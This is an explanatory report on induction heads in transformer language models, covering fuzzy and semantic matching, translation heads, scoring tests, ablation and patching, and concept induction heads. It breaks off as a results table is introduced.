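# Semantic induction heads and cross-language matching in language models

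## What is an induction head, and what makes one fuzzy or semantic?

An induction head is a part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that continues a text by repeating patterns from earlier in it. If the current word has appeared before, the head finds the word that followed it last time and makes that word more likely to come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these heads while analyzing very small models, as described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that such heads might be responsible for most of what large models learn from their prompts.

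Copying the exact word is only the simplest version. Some heads also respond when the earlier word resembles the current one, such as the same word in another language. Others attend to one word and promote a different word that grammar or general knowledge links to it. The two behaviours are easy to confuse, but the first loosens the rule for which words match, while the second loosens the rule for which word the head promotes.

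### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. "Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Given the tokens so far, the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Longer text is generated by picking one token, appending it and running the model again.

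*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in between. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list) of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block (or MLP). Each block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and any later layer can use what an earlier layer added to it.

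After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities that sum to one.

Because every block adds to the same total, the final logits are a sum with one term for each component. A researcher can therefore multiply a single component's output by the unembedding to see which next tokens' logits it raises. Most measurements of induction heads rely on this method. However, it captures only the component's direct effect on the logits and misses whatever later layers do with its output.

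Attention heads move information between positions, while feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Each attention block has several heads. The largest model that Olsson and colleagues examined has 40 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,600 in total. Each head uses 128-dimensional vectors, compared with 5,120 dimensions in the residual stream.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

Write x(j) for the residual stream at position j. In the form that Ferrando and colleagues use, an attention head adds the following vector at position i:

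out(i) = Σ over j ≤ i of a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV

The number a(i, j) is the attention weight, the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The shares sum to one, and the head can only attend to the current position and earlier ones. They come from a second formula:

a(i, ·) = softmax( x(i) · W_QK · Xᵀ / √d )

X stacks the vectors at all positions up to i, and d is the width of the head's channel. W_QK is the product of two smaller matrices. One turns the current position's vector into a "query", the other turns each available position's vector into a "key", and a position scores highly when its key has a large dot product with the query. W_OV is the product of a "value" matrix, which extracts information from the attended position, and an "output" matrix, which writes it into the residual stream.

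The QK circuit, W_QK, determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit, W_OV, determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues emphasized this split because the two circuits are separable. If two positions attend equally to the same earlier token, they receive the same vector from it, even if they differ in other ways.

Suppose one head in a one-layer model helps to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". The head attends to "keep" in both cases, so it promotes both endings each time. This also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs, and they saw them often.

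In the first layer, x(j) holds little more than the token at position j. In later layers, it also holds information that earlier layers added, and induction depends on that information.

### The induction circuit, step by step

A single head working on raw tokens can't do induction. It would need to attend to a position whose preceding token is the same as the current token, but a raw token's vector doesn't record what came before it. Two heads in different layers can do induction together.

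Olsson and colleagues use the example text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Here, we treat each word as one token.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies that token's identity into a spare part of the residual stream. The first "sat" now carries a mark that amounts to "cat came before this". The word "on" carries the mark "sat", and "mat" carries the mark "the".
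2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second "cat". It forms its keys from the marks and ignores the words that carry them. Only one position has the mark "cat", namely "sat", so the QK circuit sends the attention there.
3. The OV circuit then uses the word itself. It writes a vector into the current position that the unembedding turns into a higher logit for "sat".

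After the model appends "sat", the same steps promote "on", then "the", then "mat". If the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction head in Elhage and colleagues' models attends to a marker at the start of the text and contributes nothing.

At the second "the", strict matching favours "mat", which carries the mark "the". Both occurrences of "cat" carry the mark "The", which is a different token because of its capital. A head that treats the two spellings as nearly the same would split its attention between "mat" and "cat". Matching on "on the" instead of "the" alone would settle the choice in favour of "mat", and Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that match loosely on several preceding tokens at once.

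Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the output of the earlier head feeds the keys of the later one. In the circuit they analyzed, the first head mainly attends to the previous token, whatever it is, and the second head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Demidov and Goswami (2024) mistakenly assign this search to the first head in *Induction*, a set of university course notes. The notes are more useful on later work by Aditya Singh and colleagues, who held parts of the computation fixed during training to see which ones must form before the circuit works. They divided the computation into previous-token copying, matching of queries to keys, and copying to the output.

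Olsson and colleagues also report signs that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, builds the circuit another way. In this version, an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and fetches their positions in the text. The induction head shifts those positions forward by one and attends to the tokens there.

Elhage and colleagues tested the two-head account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, ran a stricter check in two-layer models, described in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. He replaced each head's real attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from deleting the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, "always attend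 one back" recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a simple rule of exact matching, with the start of the text as fallback, recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. Roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect was therefore not explained by these rules, even in a tiny model.

The rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] applies to any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data. It is only a rule of thumb, and it sometimes makes predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the stretch of training in which induction heads form. The model became much better at completing the name "Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

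### Prefix matching and copying

Reading the circuit off the weights is feasible in a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks but very hard in a large model. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). A head that passes both tests on exact tokens is a token induction head. Part of the published wording for prefix matching says that the head attends to tokens "followed by" the current one, which is backwards, but the gloss next to it correctly says that the head attends to what induction would predict.

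Each property has a score, an average over ten samples.

To compute the prefix matching score, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common tokens in the vocabulary, and repeat the sequence four times after a start token. The score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so a head that attends only to those tokens scores 1.

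The copying score uses a sample of 25 random tokens without repetition. The head's direct effect on every logit is computed, the mean is subtracted, and negative values are set to zero, so that only the raised logits remain. The score is the rise for the attended token as a share of the rise for all tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Random tokens matter here because, on natural text, a cruder head can look like an induction head by attending to any earlier word that would fit well after the current one, even if that word never followed the current one before.

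One head in the 40-layer model does little besides repeat earlier text, and it has a prefix matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Most cases are less clear because the scores form a continuum. A distinct group of heads scores far above chance, but the line between induction heads and the rest is still partly a matter of choice. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores. These heads fail the definition, and they list them among their unexplained findings. Tom Lieberum applied the same criterion to the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidates there too, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

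A high score on random tokens shows that a head can copy exactly, but it doesn't show what the head does on ordinary text, where it could also use the tokens' meaning.

### Two ways to loosen the rule

The first way keeps the induction pattern but requires only a fuzzy match. Olsson and colleagues write this as [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* resembles A and B* resembles B "in some space", meaning that the model represents them by similar vectors. In their example, A and A* are the same word in two languages. Suppose a prompt contains "The cat slept" and then the beginning of its French version, "Le chat". A fuzzy head would treat "chat" as close to "cat", attend to "slept", the word after "cat", and promote "dormait". One head in their 40-layer model seems to work this way across English, French and German, and it also passes the exact-copy tests.

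An induction head can match loosely but copy exactly, or the reverse. Olsson and colleagues built a puzzle in which each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a digit for the combination, as in "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3". At the colon of a new line, one induction head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the new one but belonged to a different combination. This head matches very loosely, by category, but the digit to copy is exact. Copying can also be loose. Scherlis noted that the OV circuits of his two-layer induction heads did some fuzzy copying, raising tokens similar in meaning to the attended one, and Elhage and colleagues had seen the same thing to a small degree in the copying heads of one-layer models.

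The second way drops the requirement of repetition. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one member of a pair of related words and raise the logit of the other. They considered grammatical relations, such as a verb and its object, and knowledge-graph relations, such as a thing and its use. They call the two members the "head token" and the "tail token". Since "head" already refers to attention heads here, "source token" (the one attended to) and "target token" (the one whose logit is raised) are clearer names.

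One example compares the two kinds of head on a text of the form "a nice … a" that also contains the word "pen". At the second "a", an ordinary induction head attends to "nice", because "nice" followed "a" before, and copies it. A semantic induction head attends to "pen" and makes "nice" more likely as the next word, because that adjective modifies "pen", or makes "writing" more likely, because a pen is for writing. Both heads can promote "nice", the ordinary one because of word order and the semantic one because of the relation between "nice" and "pen".

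The definitions constrain different parts of a head. Induction, exact or fuzzy, requires the head to attend to whatever came after the earlier match. Ren and colleagues' definition instead constrains what the OV circuit writes when the head attends to "pen", whatever the reason it attends there. Nothing in the text has to resemble the current word. They score heads with a relation index, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the rise for the target token with the rise for the other tokens already in the text.

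The two definitions overlap somewhat, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. A translating head that attends to "slept" and promotes "dormait" also promotes a word other than the one it attends to, and one could call "is a translation of" a relation. A single head could meet both definitions. But evidence that a head matches "chat" with "cat" is not evidence that it links "pen" with "writing", or vice versa.

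Later writing uses these names more loosely. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) gives the exact rule, [A][B] … [A] → [B], and in the same sentence credits it with "exact or approximate repetition", so one name covers both the strict and the fuzzy case. "Semantic induction head" is even easier to misread. Ren and colleagues coined it for a head that promotes a related word, but it sounds like a head that does induction on meanings, which is the fuzzy match. From here on, this report uses the term only in their sense.

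### Two things called in-context learning

The main claim about induction heads concerns in-context learning, in which a model gets better at something because of what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, which can give different results.

The first measure tracks loss along a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. It tends to fall as the text goes on and the model has more context. Olsson and colleagues summarize this fall as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative number means more in-context learning. They acknowledge that the two positions are arbitrary and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

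The second is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model solves a new example of a task after seeing a handful of solved ones. For instance, the prompt might list English words with their French translations, then give an English word for the model to translate. People outside this research usually mean this kind of learning when they talk about in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues chose the first because it doesn't depend on which tasks are selected, though they accepted that it can't isolate a specific skill. Ren and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, arguing that falling loss shows that context helps but not what the model has learned from it.

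We can't simply treat evidence about falling loss as evidence about few-shot accuracy. A novel that keeps repeating a character's surname gets easier to predict as it goes on, and exact copying is enough to explain that. But given the prompt "sea → mer, cat →", a token induction head will promote "mer", because "mer" followed the earlier arrow. The right answer, "chat", appears nowhere in the prompt, so a head can't copy it. If induction heads do help here, they must do so through a looser mechanism or as one step in a longer computation.

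### Ablation and activation patching

Attention patterns and logit scores suggest what a head does. Researchers test whether the head matters by altering the model's computation while it runs.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measures how the model's performance changes. In a full ablation, the replacement affects every later layer, including where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues mostly use a narrower version. They run the model once and save all the attention patterns, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved patterns forced back in. This preserves the head's effect on where later heads attend, so it would leave most of a previous-token head's role in induction intact. Ablation can also make a head look less or more important than it is. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may have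 almost no effect. Zeroing an unimportant head can make it look important by disrupting a later feed-forward block that had adapted to the head's typical output.

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. Suppose one prompt should continue with "sat" and another with "ran". A researcher records a head's output on the first prompt and substitutes it for the head's output on the second. If the prediction shifts towards "sat", the head's output encoded that word, or something close enough to it for later layers to use.

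## How can an induction head match a word with its translation or a near-synonym?

The evidence that induction heads can match by meaning begins with two heads that Olsson and colleagues examined in their 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model. One follows a sentence through its translations, and the other sorts short phrases into categories. Both pass the random-token tests, and they score higher on prefix matching than the head the paper uses as its example of plain copying.

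| Head | Layer (of 40) | Prefix matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

### The translation head

Olsson and colleagues gave the model the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen", followed by its French and German translations, "C'est le plus grand temple que j'ai jamais vu" and "Das ist der größte Tempel, den ich je gesehen habe". As the model reads a translation, the head attends to earlier words that correspond to the next word in the translation. At the French "temple", for example, the head should attend to the English "that", which followed "temple" in the English sentence and corresponds to "que", the next French word.

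When a text repeats exactly, an induction head attends the same distance back at every step, so a plot of attended position against current position shows a straight line parallel to the diagonal. The translation head's attention roughly follows such a line but deviates from it, because the languages use different numbers of tokens and order their words differently. "Largest" is one word in English and two in French, so the attended position in the English has to stay the same for a step. Translated word for word, the German sentence ends "I ever seen have", so the attended position has to jump.

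The German ending is also a problem for the simple rule of attending to whatever followed the matching word. At "gesehen" ("seen"), a head following that rule would attend to the full stop that ended the English sentence. But the German sentence is still missing "habe", whose English counterpart is further back, in "I've". To attend there, the head's query must reflect what the German sentence still lacks, as well as the current word.

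The copying score of 0.20 is low for an induction head, just above the middle of the scale. A low score makes sense for a translating head, since strongly promoting the English word it attended to would push that word into a French sentence. The score may also be too low because Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left the start token out of the copying test. They note that some prefix-matching heads get anomalously low scores without one.

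The head's direct effect on the logits in the translation example is similarly imprecise. On balance the head pushes towards the right words, but it doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation, even when it attends to the matching word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further. That is plausible, since 33 layers follow the head, but they didn't test it.

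Olsson and colleagues note that earlier translation models similarly attended to the word they were about to translate, and that speech recognition systems attend to the stretch of audio they are about to transcribe. Those systems were built for one task, whereas this head is part of a general language model and also repeats random tokens.

### The pattern-matching head

The other head performs a task with months, colours, animals and fruits, in which a digit labels each pair of words by category. For example, "June grape" gets the digit 1 because it pairs a month with a fruit. Olsson and colleagues chose each line's category and words at random.

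An exact-match rule is little help here. The current token is always a colon, and every earlier digit follows a colon, so all the digits match equally well. A head that attended to them evenly would put about a quarter of its attention on lines of the right category, whereas this head put 65% there. At the colon after "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to the line for "April fish" and largely skipped "grey bird".

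For this to work, the vector at the new colon must hold a summary of the categories on its line, something like "a month, then a fruit", and the key at each earlier digit must hold the same kind of summary of its own line. No single token contains this information, so earlier layers have to collect it from the words and carry it to the colon and the digit. The copying score of 0.69, far above the translation head's, is consistent with a head that only has to repeat a digit.

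Olsson and colleagues place this head in layer 8 in their table but in layer 26 in their text, and both the web and PDF versions contain the discrepancy. The difference matters because a head in layer 26 would have many more layers before it to build the categories.

Olsson and colleagues present these two hand-picked heads from one model as anecdotal examples, so the examples don't show how common such heads are.

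### Matching as a similarity score

Attention compares words by taking dot products of their vectors, not by testing whether the words are the same. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction therefore score nearly as high as two identical ones. If earlier layers have given "cat" and "chat" similar vectors, a head that attends to an earlier "chat" will also attend to an earlier "cat".

As a made-up example, suppose that a text contains "the cat sleeps" and later "le chat", and that queries and keys have just two components, roughly "cat-like" and "article-like".

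1. The current word "chat" produces the query (0.9, 0.1).
2. The position of "sleeps" carries a mark for the word before it, "cat", which gives the key (1, 0). The position of "cat" carries a mark for "the", which gives the key (0, 1).
3. The dot products are 0.9 for "sleeps" and 0.1 for "cat". Let the head's weights scale them up by 5, so the scores are 4.5 and 0.5.
4. Softmax compares e^4.5, about 90, with e^0.5, about 1.6. "Sleeps" receives 90/(90 + 1.6), or 98% of the attention.

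A perfect match, with the query (1, 0), would have given "sleeps" 99% of the attention. The translation lowers that share only slightly because softmax exaggerates the gap between a good match and a poor one.

Without the factor of 5, the same vectors give "sleeps" only 69% of the attention. A longer text also dilutes the match. With a hundred unrelated positions that each score 0.5, the share for "sleeps" drops to about 35%, and the scale would have to double to 10 to bring it back to about 97%.

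The similarity that lets a head match a word with its translation also lets it match related words with different meanings. Suppose the text also contains "the dog barks", and the key for "dog" is (0.7, 0.3) because dogs and cats have much in common. "Barks" then scores 3.3 and takes just over a fifth of the attention, while the share on "sleeps" falls to about three quarters.

After the head attends to "sleeps", the model still has to produce the French word "dort". If the OV circuit copied literally, it would raise the logit of "sleeps" in the middle of a French sentence. Either the OV circuit must write something closer to the word's meaning, or a later layer must turn "sleeps" into "dort". Later researchers call heads of the first kind concept induction heads.

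For a fuzzy match, the information that the previous-token head copies from "cat" to the next position must include the part of the representation that "cat" shares with "chat". If earlier layers produce this shared part, they must add it at "cat" before the previous-token head copies it. Alternatively, the induction head's query and key weights could map the two words' different vectors to nearby points. Olsson and colleagues favoured more complex QK circuits and more abstract features as the explanation, but they couldn't reverse-engineer heads in models of this size.

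### Tracing attention to features

With more recent methods, researchers can check parts of this account in a real model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break each residual stream vector into a sum of "features". A feature is a direction that becomes active for something recognisable, such as the word "Sally" or the name of an aunt or uncle.

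An attention score is linear in the query position's vector and also linear in the key position's vector, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

score(i, j) = Σ over m, n of a_m · b_n · ( f_m · W_QK · f_nᵀ ) + remainder

a_m is the strength of feature f_m at the current position, b_n is the strength of feature f_n at the attended position, and the remainder contains bias terms and anything the features don't capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which feature pairs account for most of the score.

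Kamath and colleagues applied this to "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An exact induction head would attend to a word that came after "Aunt". The scores of the heads responsible came instead from a general preference for names, together with a match on names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" feature at "Sally" in the 3–10% of the model's heads that contributed most. They made this change only in the computation of attention, so the word itself was still there to copy. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. They suspect they needed to alter so many heads because downstream heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the unaltered heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

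This is good causal evidence that a category can steer induction, at least on this prompt. But it doesn't fully explain the attention pattern. Softmax makes the attention on each position depend on the scores of the others, so a head can attend to one word because the other words score low, and the method doesn't automatically reveal such effects. Kamath and colleagues also set aside word position, which would matter in a text that mentions several aunts.

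*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) traced a loose match in the same model. One head attended from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The main query-side feature represented an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's output was plain copying, since it attended to a line break and promoted another one. Luger and colleagues conclude that this head's looseness is entirely in its QK circuit.

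They also found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same place in two lists. Synonyms aren't on this list, though "aunt" and "uncle" are a similar sort of match. The rhyme head, the only one they traced in full, is an easy case in one respect because the line break is the same in both places and can be copied literally. A translating head can't copy literally, so the trace supports the similarity account of attention but doesn't show how "sleeps" becomes "dort".

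Other heads in *HeadVis* show that similarity in the residual stream is neither necessary nor sufficient for a match. One head helps the model repeat relevant content, such as the right option in a multiple-choice question. Its key weights bring together some features that are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, so a head can create similarity that earlier layers didn't supply.

A different head does the opposite. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. The researchers compared the country and city vectors using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). In the residual stream, the average similarity between a country and its own cities is 0.17.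 After the head applies its query and key weights, this average falls to −0.47, while the similarity between a country and foreign cities stays close to zero. The similarity account still holds for this head, but only if similarity is measured after the head transforms the vectors.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives a similar explanation without a trained autoencoder. In its account, attention scores are high when query and key features align within a low-rank subspace, which spans only a few of the directions available to the head.

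A head can also turn the word it attends to into a different one, such as its antonym. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries information from "small" to "big". Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side moved the model towards "petit" ("small") and near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. This isn't induction, because the prompt contains no earlier pair for the heads to repeat.

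*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examined the reverse case, in which "large" leads to "small", in a model with sparse attention. Five late attention links accounted for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the "small" logit. The paper reports agreement with Kamath and colleagues, but the details differ. There, features for "opposite" acted mainly on the keys, while the queries depended on features for bracketed tokens. The two analyses agree that a few attention links connect the antonyms, but agree less clearly on what activates those links.

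### Matching on the context as well as the word

The same comparison can also make matching stricter. A word often appears several times with different continuations, and a head that treats every occurrence alike will split its attention among them. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in layer 15 of the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B by repeating a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third spread its attention over all of them. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it.

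Scrambling a phrase makes its word order unhelpful but keeps the same words. A head that matched only the current word would still find it in the scrambled phrase, so these heads must be using information about the surrounding words.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built a harder test. They put eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence of 256 tokens. In a three-token example with the orders "b c a" and "c b a", "c" is followed by "a" in the first and by "b" in the second, so a head must also use the tokens before "c" to pick the right continuation. In another version of the test, the orders themselves formed repeating patterns.

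Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. Saanum and colleagues found "adaptive" induction heads, which came to attend to continuations from the right order as the sequence went on, and "static" ones, which didn't. The adaptive heads were in later layers. Luger and colleagues likewise found literal copying mostly in early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and looser matching in middle layers. The translation head in layer 7 of 40 is rather early by comparison, though the models and the kinds of matching differ.

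When Saanum and colleagues set the output of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This shows that the models need induction heads for the task, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the adaptive heads, because the experiment removed the static ones as well.

The information about context seems to come from other heads. Saanum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current group of tokens had the same order as the group before it. For several heads, which they call context matching heads, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. One of these heads, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always attends to the previous token, like the first head in the basic induction circuit.

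They then removed that head. An induction head in the next layer still mostly attended to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right order. If the removed head had supplied only the identity of the previous token, the induction head should have lost the ability to find these positions at all. Presumably, other heads still supplied the previous token. Saanum and colleagues suggest that a chain of heads that each look one token back can pass information along from further away.

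Removing all the context matching heads sharply reduced both the models' accuracy and the induction heads' ability to attend to the right order. Removing random sets of other heads had much less effect. The team repeated some of the experiments on four other models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and reports finding the same circuit.

In the toy example, context adds further components to the query and the key. The keys for two occurrences of "cat" would then match on the word but differ on what came before it, and the head would attend more to the occurrence whose context is more similar to the current one. The head is doing a nearest-neighbour search over whatever information the vectors hold, which may be the exact token, its meaning, its sound, its surroundings or a mixture.

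Saanum and colleagues also tested ordinary sentences. In one, a visitor sees the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then recalls seeing the Alamo and liking "San". An adaptive head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head in layer 2 attended about equally to both. The pattern held on average over 16 sentences, each tested with the two options in both orders.

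The preceding words don't explain this example as they do the random sequences. The model reads the first "Antonio" before the text mentions the Alamo, so the key there can't contain information about the visit. Either the model already links the two from training, or earlier layers have used the later mention of the Alamo to add "Antonio" to the query. Another of the sentences uses invented planets, so the model can't have learned that link in training. Still, the evidence here consists of attention scores, and attention to a word doesn't guarantee that it influenced the answer. Jain and Wallace made that point in 2019, reporting a low correlation between attention weights and the importance of input features.

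### Why the same head copies random tokens

It may seem odd that a head which follows translations should also repeat strings of random tokens. Olsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations.

One explanation is that the head follows a general rule of attending to the earlier counterpart of the token that comes next, and literal copying is a special case. When the earlier passage is in the same language, the counterpart of each word is the word itself, so the head repeats the text exactly. The same happens with random tokens, because the closest match to a token is the token itself.

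An induction head may either copy a word literally or translate it, depending on which of its inputs matter. It would copy when it works from the raw tokens, and translate when it works from representations that earlier layers have built, in which an English word and its French counterpart are close together.

In a variant of the aunt prompt, the first sentence contains "Aunt Mary Sue", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that two kinds of feature match contributed to the attention scores. One was ordinary induction, in which "Mary" on the query side paired with "token after Mary" on the key side. The other paired "name of aunt/uncle" on the query side with the same feature on the key side. The cross terms between the two were weak.

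This seems to fit the second explanation better, since the exact match and the category match contribute separately. But the explanations may be more compatible than they appear. Attention scores are sums, so a head can follow one general rule, attending wherever query and key agree, while several independent sources contribute to that agreement. On random tokens, the sources that depend on meaning would contribute little, leaving the exact match.

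It's also possible that some heads do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one. Its query, key and output vectors fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours. It isn't an induction head, but it shows that two behaviours in one head need not share a mechanism. Olsson and colleagues didn't run the test that would settle this for the translation head, which is to remove the meaning-based part of its input and see whether exact copying survives.

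### What random tokens can't show

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay informed by six months of interpretability research at Redwood Research, objects to how people use the random-token tests. People use "induction head" for both the two-head mechanism and the behaviour on random tokens, but a head in a large model may show the behaviour without using the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but people describing their work often explain the small circuit and then attribute the abilities of large models to it.

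The essay's more damaging objection is that random tokens remove grammar, topic and meaning, leaving repetition as almost the only useful pattern. A head that does something complicated on ordinary text may then fall back on induction. A high score shows what the head does when it has no other cue, which may be a small part of what it normally does. For example, no one would guess from its scores of 0.85 and 0.20 that Olsson and colleagues' own translation head works with French or German.

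Another example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Four of its heads are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying on random tokens. Two of them detect that "John" has appeared twice, and their output affects where later heads attend. The other two are among those later heads and copy "Mary" to the end. These scores put all four heads in the same class, although they do different jobs.

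The tests can miss heads as well. In a reply to a comment on the essay, its author describes an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant context in a single head's input with text from another document and measured how much the model's loss rose. Some heads depended heavily on distant context even though they scored low as induction heads. It isn't clear whether they perform a kind of induction that only works on natural text or do something else.

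Luger and colleagues used ordinary text instead of random tokens in their induction score, but the score still counts attention only where the earlier token is identical to the current one. A head that always matched "chat" with "cat" would not score any higher for it, so they found the rhyme head's looser behaviour by looking at the examples on which it attended most strongly.

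## What happens to translation and synonym copying when heads are removed or swapped?

The basic induction circuit copies one token at a time. This is a problem for translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits the French "flocon" into "floc" and "on" but keeps the English "flake" whole. A head that attends to the token after the earlier match attends to "floc", which has no English translation. Similarly, if the tokenizer splits "capacitor" into "cap" and "acitor", the model has to write "acitor" after "cap", but no piece of the French "condensateur" corresponds to "acitor".

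A head could avoid the problem by copying the meaning of the whole word and leaving later layers to produce it in the right language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads, which they call concept induction heads, in four open models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They then removed the heads and moved their outputs between prompts, neither of which Olsson and colleagues had done with their translation head.

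### Finding heads that carry a whole word

Feucht and colleagues use the example of "cardinals", which a tokenizer splits into "card" and "inals". Early layers have to combine the two pieces into one meaning, and they can only do so at "inals", because no position receives information from later positions. A head that copies from "card" can therefore help the model write "card" but not "inals", whereas a head that copies the combined word should help with both.

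To find the second kind, the researchers tested heads one at a time:

1. They ran the model on a text where it was about to repeat a multi-token word, and recorded one head's output at the position just before the repeat.
2. They inserted that output at the corresponding position in a different sequence.
3. They measured how much the probability of the word's second token rose at the following position.

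This rise is the head's concept copying score. The measurement is taken one position after the swap, so the swapped vector can affect it only through later heads that carry the information forward.

The researchers ignored the rise in the word's first token, since either kind of head could cause it. For the token copying score, they used random tokens and measured the rise in the next one. They also checked whether any heads promoted the second of two random tokens, which would suggest that a head copies a short list of tokens rather than a word. Those effects were weaker.

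Individual heads have small effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b, head 1 in layer 14, raises the second token's probability by 0.0011, and the next-best head scores roughly a tenth as high. The later experiments therefore intervene on dozens of heads at once.

The two scores are negatively correlated across heads in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Token induction heads tend to attend to the next token to copy, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of a multi-token word, where the combined meaning is. Strict prefix matching would put the attention on "card", so concept induction heads depart from the basic rule in both where they attend and what they copy. These tendencies are noisy, and each model has a few heads that seem to do both kinds of copying.

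### Removing the heads

Feucht and colleagues tested the heads on numbered vocabulary lists. A prompt might contain ten French words, then a heading for the English translations and the first nine answers, and the model has to supply the tenth. In other tasks, the model has to give synonyms, antonyms, or capital letters, or exactly copy English words or nonsense strings made from random tokens. The translation lists cover five languages, and each task has 1,024 prompts.

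The researchers ranked heads by how well they copied, without testing translation, so damage to translation isn't a by-product of how the heads were chosen. They then removed the heads in order of rank, replacing each head's output with its average over 1,024 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text. The results for Llama-2-7b are below.

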